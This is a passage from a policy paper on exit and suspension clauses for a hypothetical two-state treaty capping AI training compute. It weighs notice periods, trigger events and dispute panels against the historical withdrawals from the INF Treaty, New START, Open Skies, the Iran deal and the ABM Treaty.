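These periods are short compared with other treaties. Finke reports that four months would be at only the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied. A state that believes its survival is at risk will not wait long. Three months is a short time to build a nuclear arsenal from nothing, but it is long enough to train several AI models.

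### What the AI drafts propose

Article XV of the MIRI draft keeps the traditional grounds for withdrawal but requires much longer notice. A party may withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, after giving the agreement's technical body 12 months' notice. Scher and colleagues cite the Outer Space Treaty, which also requires a year. They want the other parties to have time to make sure the departing state will be unable to build dangerous AI, and the draft gives that state extensive duties during the notice period.

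That reason does not apply to the two-state agreement, which neither limits capability nor requires a departing state to dismantle anything. Article XV also omits the duty, found in both the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, to describe the extraordinary events. Scher and colleagues could easily add it. State B could then offer better monitors if State A said it was leaving because the current ones no longer worked. Without an explanation, State B would have to guess, and might conclude that State A had made a breakthrough.

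One of the draft's authors has since said in an online discussion that the team has no particular expertise in these terms and that negotiators would probably rework them heavily. The author did not have much confidence in the terms, but also doubted that many states would want to leave, because members would have chips to run existing AI models while outsiders might be denied them. This argument is more convincing for a small country than for the United States or China, which would lead the coalition and could make many of their own chips.

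Finke recommends a fixed five-year term for an agreement between NATO members and China that caps training compute. During that term, a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Before the term ended, any party could withdraw because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

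He derives the four months from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If a signatory gave notice on the first day of construction, it would be free of the cap when the new centre opened. If it discovered the project two months after construction began, the outsider would have a two-month head start.

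The scenario barely covers cheating by parties to the agreement, who may already have a building and chips. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships from 1922, and the disputes over withdrawal from other treaties. The comparison is weak, because any party to the naval treaty could end it after a minimum term with two years' notice and no stated reason. Without an exit clause, a state that could no longer verify the agreement would have to wait for the five-year term to end, or cheat.

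### Events that could trigger a response

The parties could also name some of the events that would justify a response, instead of leaving "extraordinary" undefined. The table gives six candidates for the two-state agreement, with suggested responses.

| Event | Evidence | First response | Stronger response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven undeclared run | Site records, matching power data, the trained model | Partial suspension | Withdraw if State B repeats it or gains a lasting lead |
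| Refused inspection | Inspectors' dated report of the request and the reply | Inquiry, with a deadline in days | Suspend if State B also refuses reasonable alternatives |
| Unexplained chips above a set amount | Production, import and power data compared with the inventory | Inquiry | Suspend if the gap remains; withdraw if a large hidden cluster turns up |
| Monitoring outage beyond a set time | Device logs, a new chip count | Inquiry and a halt at the site | Suspend if State B caused the outage or blocks repairs |
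| Algorithmic progress that defeats the threshold | Tests of models trained below it | Joint review | Withdraw if no workable threshold can be agreed |
| Dangerous project outside the agreement | Satellite images, chip shipments, intelligence | Joint consultation | Suspend by consent; withdraw if the parties cannot stop the project |

An undeclared run is the clearest ground for suspension, but State B might divide the run among several companies. Daley distinguishes this problem of accounting and attribution from hiding a cluster, which is a problem of detection. Unless the agreement specifies how to add up the parts, State B can claim that no part crossed the threshold.

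The number of unexplained chips that triggers the clause has to be larger than the error in the estimate. Estimates of the chips smuggled into China differ by more than a million, so a gap of 100,000 between State A's estimate and State B's inventory should prompt questions, but it would not prove a violation. Finding 100,000 undeclared chips in a warehouse would be much stronger evidence.

A monitoring outage is easy to prove but can be harmless. The permitted length should depend on the number of chips affected, because a large site can do more during a short outage. The parties might set the limit at a tenth of the computing in a threshold run, or about 290,000 chip-days:

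- 29 days at a site with 10,000 chips
- 2.9 days at a site with 100,000 chips
- 14 hours at a site with 500,000 chips

The limit should apply to the total over a year. Otherwise, State B could save a partly trained model at the end of each outage, resume training during the next, and complete the run in a little over ten outages, each just below the limit.

Unlike the other events, algorithmic progress and outside projects involve no wrongdoing by either party, so suspending reports to punish State B would make no sense. The first step should be to change the agreement. At the threefold yearly rate assumed earlier, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about 2.1 years. It would fall by a factor of 27 in the three years between full review conferences in the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues therefore let the technical body test new models and change the threshold between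 conferences, unless the Executive Council vetoes the change. In a two-state agreement, either government could use such a veto to keep an outdated threshold, which would give the other a good reason to leave.

### Automatic or discretionary triggers

An automatic trigger sets off an agreed response without a further political decision. For instance, if a site exceeds its outage limit, operations there stop and inspectors recount the chips. A response that State B knows will follow deters it more than one that State A might decide not to carry out. It also avoids weeks of argument, during which a training run on 100,000 chips could finish.

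However, a fixed rule cannot allow for facts its drafters did not foresee. If an earthquake cut the power to every sensor in a region, an automatic suspension would stop cooperation just when State B needed help repairing them. Officials with discretion could recognise an accident, but they could also ignore a real violation because they wanted a trade deal.

False alarms are a bigger problem when the response is severe. Suppose each of the six triggers has an independent 3% chance per year of going off by mistake. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 17% in any year and 60% over five years. If every trigger led to automatic withdrawal, two honest states would have only a 40% chance of completing the five-year term that Finke recommends. If the triggers led only to inquiries, the same errors would result in some unnecessary inspections.

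It therefore seems best to make the early, reversible steps automatic and leave withdrawal to a political decision. Any trigger could lead to a request for data, and a long outage could lead to a short halt at one site. A proven violation could lead to partial suspension unless both governments agreed to prevent it, much like the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran. Withdrawal is harder to reverse, and no formula could cover everything a government would want to consider first.

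A published trigger also lets State B work out how much it can hide without prompting an inquiry. If an inquiry begins at 100,000 unexplained chips, State B might hide 99,000 and finish a threshold run in 29 days. The parties could set the trigger well below the amount they can tolerate, but this would produce more false alarms.

They could also keep the exact line secret. Suppose a computer picks a random number between 50,000 and 100,000 each year and the secretariat keeps it sealed. Even if State A could count hidden chips perfectly, a State B with 75,000 hidden chips would have only an even chance of staying below the line. To be safe, State B would have to hide fewer than 50,000, and a threshold run would then take at least 58 days. Crossing the secret line should start only an inquiry, since a government would find it hard to justify suspending a treaty over a line its rival could not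 see. State A would keep its other rights, and a hidden cluster that violated the agreement would still be a violation even if it was below the line.

### Who judges the facts

State A could decide for itself whether a trigger event has occurred, as it would under a supreme-interests clause. It could then use secret intelligence, act quickly and avoid being outvoted by rivals. But a government that wants to leave anyway could claim that almost any gap in the data exceeds the limit.

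Handing the decision to technical experts would make it harder for a government to leave on a pretext. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a proposal to give experts a different decision. Under the proposed treaty, AI development would pause when AI safety institutes found that its risks had become unacceptable. Governments might accept experts' judgement on a model's risks more readily than on whether a rival threatened their survival. The experts might also disagree, or their governments might put pressure on them.

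The voting rules could make a panel useless. Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, a party must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. An unresolved complaint can then go to the US-China Executive Council. With only two members, the accused can block any finding against it if it can vote and decisions need both members' consent, while the accuser decides alone if the accused cannot vote. Scher and colleagues allow for adding members, but the draft's dispute procedure does not solve this problem for a council of two.

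The Vienna Convention's rules for its conciliation commission prevent deadlock. Each side appoints two conciliators, only one of whom may be its own national, and the four choose a chair. If either side fails to appoint its conciliators, or the four cannot agree on a chair, the UN Secretary-General makes the appointment. The commission decides by majority. A compute agreement could use the same method to appoint a standing panel before any dispute arises, and give it days instead of a year to report.

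The panel should decide only questions it can answer from evidence, such as whether a run took place, how long a sensor was off, or whether the monitoring still meets the agreed standard. This would be especially useful when State A cannot tell whether State B is cheating but can prove that the monitoring would miss a violation. If the agreement requires a 90% chance of finding a hidden cluster and staged violations show that the real chance is 30%, the panel can confirm the failure without accusing anyone. State A would then have solid grounds for suspending some of its obligations until both sides repaired the system.

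State A would still decide whether to leave, but the panel's finding could affect how soon the exit took effect. For example, it could take effect three months after notice if the panel confirmed a trigger event, and 12 months after notice if it did not. A government that withdrew against the panel's advice would also have to explain why.

### Three months or twelve

Suppose State A gives notice because it suspects State B of a secret training run but cannot prove it. State A must keep declaring its own runs and admitting monitors until the notice expires. State B may be cheating, or it may be an honest partner that will soon be unable to monitor State A's training. The table uses the same chip speed and yearly fall in compute needs as before.

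| During or after the notice period | 3 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Secret threshold runs State B can finish on 10,000 chips | None | 1 |
| Secret threshold runs State B can finish on 100,000 chips | 3 | 12 |
| Secret threshold runs State B can finish on 500,000 chips | 15 | 63 |
| Time until State A could lawfully finish an undeclared run on 100,000 chips | 4 months | 13 months |
| Fall in compute needed for the same capability by the end of the notice | 24% | 67% |

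If State B is cheating, the longer notice period gives it nine more months to train in secret and read State A's declarations. State A can at least keep training its own models during the notice period. Under a cap like the one in the MIRI draft, State A would also have to limit its own training for a year while State B exceeded the cap, which would make a long notice period far more dangerous.

If State B is honest, the longer notice period protects it. With three months' notice, State A could finish its first undeclared run about four months after announcing its departure. The fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build, so State B would have almost no margin if it needed new capacity to keep up. According to Finke, the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale centre takes 12 months. With a year's notice, State B might have one running before State A could train in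 secret.

A longer notice period also gives the two sides more time to discover that State A was wrong. The Vienna Convention allows a state to revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect. If there is a 10% chance each month that new evidence will clear an honest State B and persuade State A to stay, the chance of avoiding a mistaken exit is 27% over three months and 72% over 12.

Whether the longer notice is better for State A depends on p, the probability that State B is cheating. If State A loses 30 from a mistaken exit, as before, the extra nine months reduce its expected loss by 13.4 when State B is honest. Suppose that when State B is cheating, State A loses 4 for each month it waits, or 36 over the nine months. The longer notice is then better for State A only if p is below 27%. A state that has already decided to leave will usually put p higher than that and want to go sooner,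 while an honest State B will want it to wait. They are more likely to agree on a notice period while drafting the treaty, when neither knows which of them will one day want to leave.

A state that claims a breach might stop complying immediately, even if the treaty requires it to wait. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), the United States suspended its participation in the INF Treaty when it submitted its six months' notice, and Russia suspended its own in response. A 12-month notice period would therefore most constrain a state that had no breach to cite, including one that had genuinely lost the ability to verify compliance.

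The agreement could give different obligations different notice periods. If the panel confirmed that monitoring no longer met the agreed standard, State A could stop announcing its training runs after three months, while both sides continued to count chips and admit inspectors for the full 12 months. State A would stop giving its plans to a state that might be cheating, and State B would still see any large movement of chips. The agreement would have to state this explicitly, because the Vienna rules do not otherwise allow a state to withdraw from only part of a treaty.

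## Cases in which a state suspended or left

Since 2002 the United States has left four agreements that limited weapons or allowed observation of military activity. Russia later left one of the four as well and suspended a fifth agreement. Only one of these cases, the US withdrawal from the INF Treaty in 2019, was mainly about alleged hidden cheating. The other disputes concerned restrictions that everyone could see, the terms of the agreement, or events outside it.

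### A missile tested in two ways

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. It allowed similar missiles on ships and aircraft, and let the parties test those on land from a fixed launcher. In 2018 Daniel Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, publicly explained how he thought Russia had used this exception to develop a forbidden missile, the 9M729. According to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Russia flew the missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, which would have been legal for a naval missile, and less than 500 km from a mobile launcher, which would have been legal for a short-range ground missile. Each kind of test looked legal unless an analyst knew that both involved the same missile.

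The United States took years to establish that Russia had violated the INF Treaty by testing a ground-launched cruise missile. The tests began in 2008. The Obama administration told Congress of its concerns in late 2011, raised them with Russia in May 2013 and publicly accused Russia of the violation in July 2014. Some senators suspected that officials had kept quiet to protect New START, which the Senate was debating in 2010. According to the Congressional Research Service, Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, gave a more innocent explanation. She told Congress that the United States knew early on that Russia was testing a cruise missile, but learned only later in the series that it was ground-launched.

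By then, the treaty no longer gave the United States any right to inspect. On-site inspections had covered only agreed sites and had ended in May 2001, ten years after the two sides destroyed their last banned missiles. The treaty's commission for complaints met in November 2016 and December 2017 but did not settle the matter. The US State Department's *Russia's Violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) reports more than 30 attempts to raise the missile with Russian officials.

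For more than four years Russia denied that the missile existed. After the United States published its Russian name in late 2017, Russia acknowledged the missile but said that it had flown less than 480 km in a test at maximum range. Russia in turn said that American target missiles and armed drones violated the treaty, and that the Mk-41 launchers at a missile defence site in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States maintained that all three programmes were legal. NTI (2019), a timeline from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, dates the charge about the launchers to 28 July 2014, the same month as the American accusation.

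At a last meeting in Geneva in January 2019, Russia offered to display the missile if the United States demonstrated that its launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile and its launchers. Eight days later Russia showed the missile's canister to journalists and foreign officers, but no American or NATO officials attended. Refusing an inspection can suggest that a government wants to leave anyway, but this refusal is weaker evidence of that because the display Russia had offered would have shown little. A cruise missile's range depends on its fuel, weight and flight path, so inspectors cannot determine it by looking at a parked missile, and Russia could have displayed the missile just as easily if it had broken the treaty. It would have been harder for the United States to refuse an offer to let its technicians weigh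 the missile and measure its fuel tanks.

Donald Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. He cited Russia's violation and also China, which had never joined the treaty and was building missiles of the kind it banned. In December his secretary of state declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. The United States suspended its obligations and gave formal notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019. Russia suspended its obligations the same day, and the treaty ended on 2 August, 11 years after the first tests of the Russian missile.

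The violation probably did not meet Nitze's test of military significance, at least at first. James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, said in early 2017 that it would not give Russia a significant military advantage, though he thought it endangered American allies. By October 2018 he was calling the situation "untenable". Russia had meanwhile deployed several battalions of the missile, so the threat had grown. The United States also objected to obeying a ban that Russia ignored.

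Some people in both governments had wanted to leave the treaty before the dispute began. In 2007 the Russian defence minister told his American counterpart that Russia wanted to withdraw so that it could deploy missiles against Iran, Pakistan and China. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser in 2018, had argued for an American withdrawal in 2011, three years before the public accusation. If Coats is right, Russia stayed in the treaty and cheated because it wanted the United States to remain bound, and a legal right to withdraw does not help against a state that benefits from the other side's restraint in this way.

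Some evidence about the missile's range appeared long after the treaty ended. Ukraine's foreign minister said in October 2025 that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at his country. A military source quoted in Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) said one had flown more than 1,200 km. This supports the American charge, but the evidence comes from Russia's opponent in a war, and Russia may have improved the missile since the disputed tests.

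In August 2025 Russia announced that it no longer felt bound by "self-restrictions" on such missiles, according to TASS's *Russia no longer considers itself bound by moratorium*. The treaty had ended six years earlier, so the announcement concerned only Vladimir Putin's 2019 promise not to deploy the missiles in any region until American ones arrived there. If the United States was right about the battalions, Russia had never kept that promise. Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* reports that the foreign ministry justified the change by citing American progress towards deploying similar missiles.

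### Inspections that never resumed

New START is the closest case to State A's problem, which is that it can no longer tell whether the other side is complying. The treaty limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. By February 2023 the two had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about the location and status of their weapons.

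The United States and Russia agreed to pause New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia exempted all its sites from inspection. It said Western sanctions prevented its own inspectors from travelling. Later that year, Russia also cancelled a meeting of the treaty's commission.

In early 2023 the US State Department found Russia in non-compliance with New START for refusing inspections and failing to reschedule the meeting within 45 days. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*, the department said the lack of inspections threatened its ability to verify the warhead limit. But it did not find that Russia had exceeded the limit. It thought Russia had probably been below the limit at the end of 2022, and could not rule out a small excess earlier in the year.

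Verification of the warhead limit suffered most because satellite images show silos and submarines but not how many warheads are on each missile. In ten of the 18 yearly inspections, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads. If one Russian missile in 20 secretly carried extra warheads, ten random counts a year would have a 40% chance of finding at least one such missile in a year, and a 79% chance over three years.

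Once the counts stopped, the old results gradually went out of date. Suppose the United States had been certain in 2020 that Russia was complying, but had seen a 2% chance each year that Russia would begin adding warheads. By early 2026, the probability that Russia had done so would be about 11%, even if nothing suspicious had happened. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German experts, expected confidence in the warhead limit to fall in this way.

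Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending New START. His main complaint was that the United States was helping Ukraine, including with attacks on bases for Russia's strategic bombers, while asking to inspect such bases. Russia had also complained since 2018 that it couldn't confirm that the United States had permanently converted some bombers and submarine launch tubes so that they no longer counted toward the treaty's limits. This was a real dispute about verification, but the two sides kept inspecting each other for two years after it arose, so the war in Ukraine explains the timing of the suspension much better.

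Arms Control Association's *World Faults Russia's New START Suspension* points out that New START had no provision for suspension. Russia suspended it anyway, but said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits and continue announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The Pentagon said several times that it saw no change in Russia's strategic forces.

The United States waited until June to respond in full. The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) calls the Russian suspension legally invalid and the American steps lawful countermeasures. Meduza's *U.S. announces countermeasures in response to Russia’s violation of New START* (2023) reports that the United States stopped telling Russia where its missiles and launchers were. The United States also revoked the visas of Russian inspectors, barred inspections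 on its territory and withheld flight data from its missile tests. It said it would observe the treaty's limits as long as Russia did, and planned to keep publishing its weapon totals twice a year, according to the Arms Control Association.

This was a fairly mild response, and the United States could have reversed it quickly. American officials had already lost access to the Russian data, so they lost no further information by responding, but their response did not restore that access. From mid-2023 each government relied on its own satellites and spies to judge whether the other was keeping to the limit, which neither could check directly.

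New START expired in February 2026. Russia offered to keep the treaty's warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, and says it received no answer, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, which relays a report from the Russian state broadcaster RT. Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. China has much less reason to accept limits, since it has more than 600 warheads while the United States and Russia are each thought to have over 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

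Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement, summarised in the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) found no timetable either. Xi's own remarks left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins any talks, which may be a sign of movement.

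### Flights that Russia restricted openly

By October 2019 the members of the Open Skies Treaty had made 1,500 observation flights over each other's territory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020). Because the treaty did not limit weapons, its members' main obligation was to give each other access, and disputes over access were about that obligation.

SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, reports that the United States had complained since at least 2014 about two Russian restrictions on flights under the Treaty on Open Skies. Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 km. It also barred flights within 10 km of its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions of Georgia that it recognises as independent states. The treaty required aircraft to stay 10 km from the border of any country outside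 the treaty, so the second dispute was about whether these regions were countries, which further inspections could not have settled.

American officials later added that Russia had refused a flight over a military exercise in September 2019. They also suspected Russia of using its own flights to photograph infrastructure it might attack. Christopher Ford, the State Department official in charge, conceded that this was "not a violation per se", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Withdraw from Open Skies Treaty*.

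Before leaving, the United States raised its complaints in the treaty's commission and, from 2018, restricted some Russian flights over U.S. territory. Russia partly relented in February 2020, when it let a joint American, Estonian and Latvian flight go slightly beyond the limit over Kaliningrad. In May the United States gave six months' notice, and it left in November.

Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said the United States might reconsider leaving the Open Skies Treaty if Russia returned to full compliance. But when a reporter asked State Department official Christopher Ford what Russia would have to do, he said the government would deal with that when it came up. The administration also ignored a law requiring it to tell Congress 120 days before giving notice, according to the Arms Control Association's *Open Skies Treaty Pullout An Irresponsible National Security Misstep*. Both facts suggest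 that the government had already decided to leave. Supporters of the treaty accepted that Russia was breaking some of the rules, but argued that the violations did not defeat the treaty's purpose.

The United States lost its right to fly over Russia but kept its satellites. Its allies had fewer satellites and depended more on the flights, and the Pentagon said it would look for ways to give them other images. Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to pass pictures of Russia to the United States. When it did not get the guarantees it wanted, it left in December 2021, which ended the remaining members' flights over Russia too.

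### Leaving without a charge of cheating

When Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in May 2018, the inspectors had no complaint that would have justified withdrawal. A day after his announcement, IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano confirmed that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments (Amano, *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano Following President Trump's Announcement*, 2018). He had earlier told the agency's board that inspectors had been able to visit every place they needed to see, according to the IAEA. However, the agency's next report found that Iran could be quicker and more forthcoming about snap inspections (Israel Hayom, *IAEA*, 2018).

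UN News' *Iran deal represents ‘significant verification gain’* (2018) notes that Trump did not claim in his speech that Iran was violating the terms. He mainly objected that limits on uranium enrichment would expire within 10 to 15 years. He also said that the deal could not adequately detect cheating and gave inspectors no unqualified right to enter military sites. Israel had just published documents from an Iranian archive that showed past work on a nuclear weapon. The documents were good evidence that Iran had lied about its history, but they did not show a breach of the new limits.

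In early 2018, President Trump's administration asked Britain, France and Germany to agree to tougher terms than those of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. Iran could not have satisfied Trump by complying more fully, because he wanted a different deal. Little monitoring was lost at first when the United States left, because Iran stayed in the deal and inspectors continued their work. Iran began to cut their access later, and the largest loss came in 2021.

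The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty for reasons other than a violation. George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks, and the treaty ended in June 2002. He said the treaty prevented the United States from building defences it needed against missiles from terrorists and hostile states. He had spent much of 2001 trying to persuade Russia to abandon the treaty jointly. Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security.

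The United States stayed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty despite the treaty's best-known violation, the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. It left twelve years after the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar, and did not accuse Russia of violating the treaty when it left.

### Which exits verification caused

A government can cite verification problems when it is leaving an agreement for other reasons. One way to check whether verification was the real reason is to ask what evidence or access would have persuaded the government to stay.

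| Exit | Stated reason | From first complaint or suspicion | Monitoring lost | Role of verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, US, 2019 | A forbidden missile; China outside the treaty | 11 years | A complaints commission; inspections had ended in 2001 | Intelligence found the violation, but no inspection could settle the dispute |
| New START, Russia, suspended 2023 | American help for Ukraine | 5 years from the complaint about conversions | Inspections, notifications, data | Russia halted it because of the war |
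| Open Skies, US, 2020 | Restricted flights | About 6 years | American flights over Russia | Cited, but the facts were never in doubt |
| Open Skies, Russia, 2021 | Allies might share images with the US | 13 months after the US left | All remaining flights over Russia | A consequence of the American exit |
| Iran deal, US, 2018 | Limits that expired; weak terms | No current breach alleged | Little at first | Cited, against the inspectors' findings |
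| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, US, 2002 | Missile threats from other countries | None | A complaints commission | None |

The INF case comes closest to an exit caused by verification problems, but even there the United States believed it knew what Russia had done. Its main problem was that it could not prove this to a Russian government that denied it, or make that government stop. The United States also said it would stay if Russia verifiably destroyed the missile, which Russia could have done if it had wanted to save the treaty. No such condition existed for the Iran deal or the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and Ford did not give one for Open Skies.

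None of these states left simply because it could no longer tell whether the other was complying. The United States could not verify Russia's compliance with New START but did not withdraw. Russia, which was refusing inspections, suspended the treaty. A government that can no longer verify compliance may therefore tolerate the doubt for years, especially if it sees no sign of danger and has little to gain from a race.

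Changes of government explain the timing of the American exits better than changes in the evidence. Three of the four came between May 2018 and November 2020, under President Trump. The inspectors' findings on Iran had not worsened, and the main restrictions on Open Skies flights were years old. Only the threat from the Russian missile had grown. The Obama administration had known about the missile and stayed in the INF Treaty, and the Trump administration was still calling that treaty a pillar of international security less than a year before announcing that it would leave.

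Countries outside the treaties also influenced these decisions. Trump mentioned China when he left the INF Treaty and again when he asked for a replacement for New START, and Bush was worried about missiles from smaller states when he left the ABM Treaty. Perfect compliance by the other party would not have removed this reason to leave.

The cases have too much in common to support a general rule. The United States was a party to all five agreements, and Trump made three of the decisions, so the record might mostly reflect American politics. It also leaves out governments that considered leaving but stayed, because those decisions rarely become public.

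### The four highest scores

Strong verification does not by itself hold agreements together. In September 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University published scores for the intensity of verification in 31 arms control agreements, and none of the four with the highest scores operates today. Those four are START I, a 1991 treaty on strategic weapons (58.7 points out of 100), New START (56.8), the INF Treaty (53.7) and the Iran deal (48.8).

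The scores come from the centre's two-day research sprint in April. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, combined six features of each agreement:

- how many verification mechanisms it has
- how deep inspectors' access goes
- how far inspections start automatically, without the inspected state being able to delay or refuse them
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
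- whether the agreement provides for satellites and other national technical means

The number of mechanisms and the depth of access each have a weight of 2, and automatic inspections and coverage each have a weight of 1.5. Wan and colleagues gave less weight to features they regard as institutional background. If the remaining two features each had a weight of 1, the weights would add up to 9, and the first two would together determine 44% of the score. Users of the centre's online tool can change the weights and see how the ranking changes.

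Wan and colleagues found that more dangerous weapons get stronger verification, by 14 points on average, but with large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scores only 18.8, while the Open Skies Treaty scores 36.5, more than the average for high-risk weapons. They think politics explains the exceptions. The Americans and the Soviets could each demand strict checks because they had the same reasons to want them and similar power to insist.

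This also suggests how the top four could have ended for reasons other than their verification. Rivals ask for strict verification because they distrust each other, and the same distrust makes their agreements more likely to break down. Suppose that ten agreements between rivals have strong verification and 20 broader ones have weak verification. If 80% of agreements between rivals end within 30 years, and 20% of the others do, whatever their verification, then eight of the ten strongly verified agreements will end, compared with four of the other 20. That rate is four times as high, even though verification had no effect.

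The agreements also had different outcomes. START I expired in 2009 after its full 15-year term, and New START soon replaced it. Grouping it with the INF Treaty as an agreement that "no longer operates" wrongly implies that it failed. The Biological Weapons Convention is still in force, even though the Soviet Union ran an enormous weapons programme in violation of it. A weakly verified agreement can survive partly because nobody can prove that it has failed.

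A score based on an agreement's provisions can also differ greatly from the verification that takes place. The INF Treaty's score includes points for inspections that had ended seven years before Russia first tested the disputed missile, and New START's includes points for inspections that nobody carried out in its last six years. When the disputes reached a crisis, both treaties had much weaker verification than their scores imply.

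These cases don't show that verification prevents exits either. Coats thought that Russia began developing its missile in the mid-2000s, a few years after the INF inspections ended, so the inspections may have deterred it until then. But they covered only agreed sites and might have missed the missile, and Russia's view of its neighbours was changing at the same time. A proper test would compare similar pairs of rivals with stronger and weaker verification, year by year, and separate withdrawals from planned expiry. There are so few treaties of this kind that even this test might not give a clear answer.

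For AI, Wan and colleagues expect states to accept reporting duties and inspections triggered by agreed events more readily than deep access to systems and training data. That seems plausible for a first agreement. But a compute agreement could earn points for requiring many reports and still have little chance of finding an undeclared cluster, because the score adds up verification mechanisms and a state that wants to cheat looks for the weakest one.

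### Missiles wait, training runs finish

Governments could respond slowly under the treaties because missiles remain in place. A battalion that analysts overlook this year will probably still exist next year, and each new one adds only a little to the threat. A secret training run, by contrast, produces a finished model that State B can copy, and the evidence may disappear when the run ends. At the speed assumed earlier, State B needs 29 days to complete a threshold run on 100,000 chips.

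| Interval in the missile and warhead disputes | Length | Threshold runs on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| First INF tests to American exit | 11 years | More than 130 |
| Trump's INF announcement to exit | 286 days | 9 |
| Deadline for Russia to return to compliance | 60 days | 2 |
| Refused New START inspection to Russia's suspension | About 6 months | 6 |

The American exit from the INF Treaty would have been slow even with better detection. Officials told Congress about three years after the first tests. The United States spent the next eight years deciding when to confront Russia, making the charge public, negotiating and completing the withdrawal. If State A took as long over these steps after an instant and perfect alarm, State B could still finish about 100 runs. State A therefore needs to prepare its decisions as carefully as its sensors, by agreeing in advance who can order a halt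 or suspend declarations, and on what evidence.

The pattern set by the missile treaties fits chips much better than training runs, because chips are physical objects, a large stock takes years to build, and State A can count those it can find. If 100,000 chips were missing, State A could spend several months asking questions if it had reason to think they were not yet running. It could therefore enforce a cap on total chips with some of the patience that the missile treaties allowed, but it could not be that patient in enforcing a duty to declare each training run before it starts.

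After New START inspections stopped, American officials could still count Russia's missiles but could not see how many warheads they carried. State A would face the same problem at a declared data centre if it could still see the buildings and the power lines but no longer the workload. The main difference is that State B could switch its chips to a forbidden run overnight, while loading extra warheads onto a large missile force takes months, and American officials could hope to notice the activity. If the 2% chance of a change in behaviour applied to each month instead of each year, State A's doubt would reach 11% in six months instead of six years, and patience like that of the United States in 2023 would be much harder to justify.

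The 9M729 tests also suggest a way to cheat. State B could train a model on one cluster to just below the threshold, then move it to another and continue, so that each declaration looked legal. Under the INF Treaty's rule against a similar trick, once a party had tested a missile of a given type to a forbidden range, every missile of that type counted as forbidden, however far it flew afterwards. A compute agreement could likewise count all training that starts from an existing model as part of the original run. Inspectors would then need to recognise the same model at two sites, which State B could make difficult by altering it slightly in between.

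The motives for leaving may carry over to AI more directly than the timing. A new government could inherit an agreement it never wanted, and the expected value of a lead in AI would give it a stronger reason to leave than most of the missile disputes did. A third country outside the agreement that bought enough chips could also give a state a reason to leave, as China did in the American case against the INF Treaty. Neither perfect compliance by State B nor better monitoring would address these concerns.

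## What happens after an exit

State A's obligations end when its notice expires, but most of what the agreement produced remains. Under the two-state agreement, both sides keep all their chips and models, and State A can start an undeclared run the next day. Each side also keeps what it learned from the other.

| What a state holds at exit | Can the other side undo it? | How long it stays useful |
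|---|---|---|
| Chips built during the agreement | Yes, by removing, disabling or destroying them, if both prepared for this | Several years |
| Trained models | Hardly, because copies are easy to hide | Until better models replace them |
| Research the other side disclosed | No | Indefinitely, since later work builds on it |
| Knowledge of the other side's sites | Only by moving or hiding the chips | Until the other side has built elsewhere |

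Plan A would give both governments common knowledge of where all existing chips are, according to *Introducing Plan A*. A list of those locations starts to go out of date once monitoring stops. If State B doubles its chips every year and keeps the new sites secret, a list that was complete when monitoring stopped covers half of its chips after one year and a quarter after two. In the first months, though, the list is still mostly accurate, and State A could use it to plan air strikes as easily as to analyze State B's computing capacity. State B therefore has a reason to move its most important chips as soon as it expects the agreement to end, and State A may then take the move as proof that it was right to leave.

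### Research that nobody can take back

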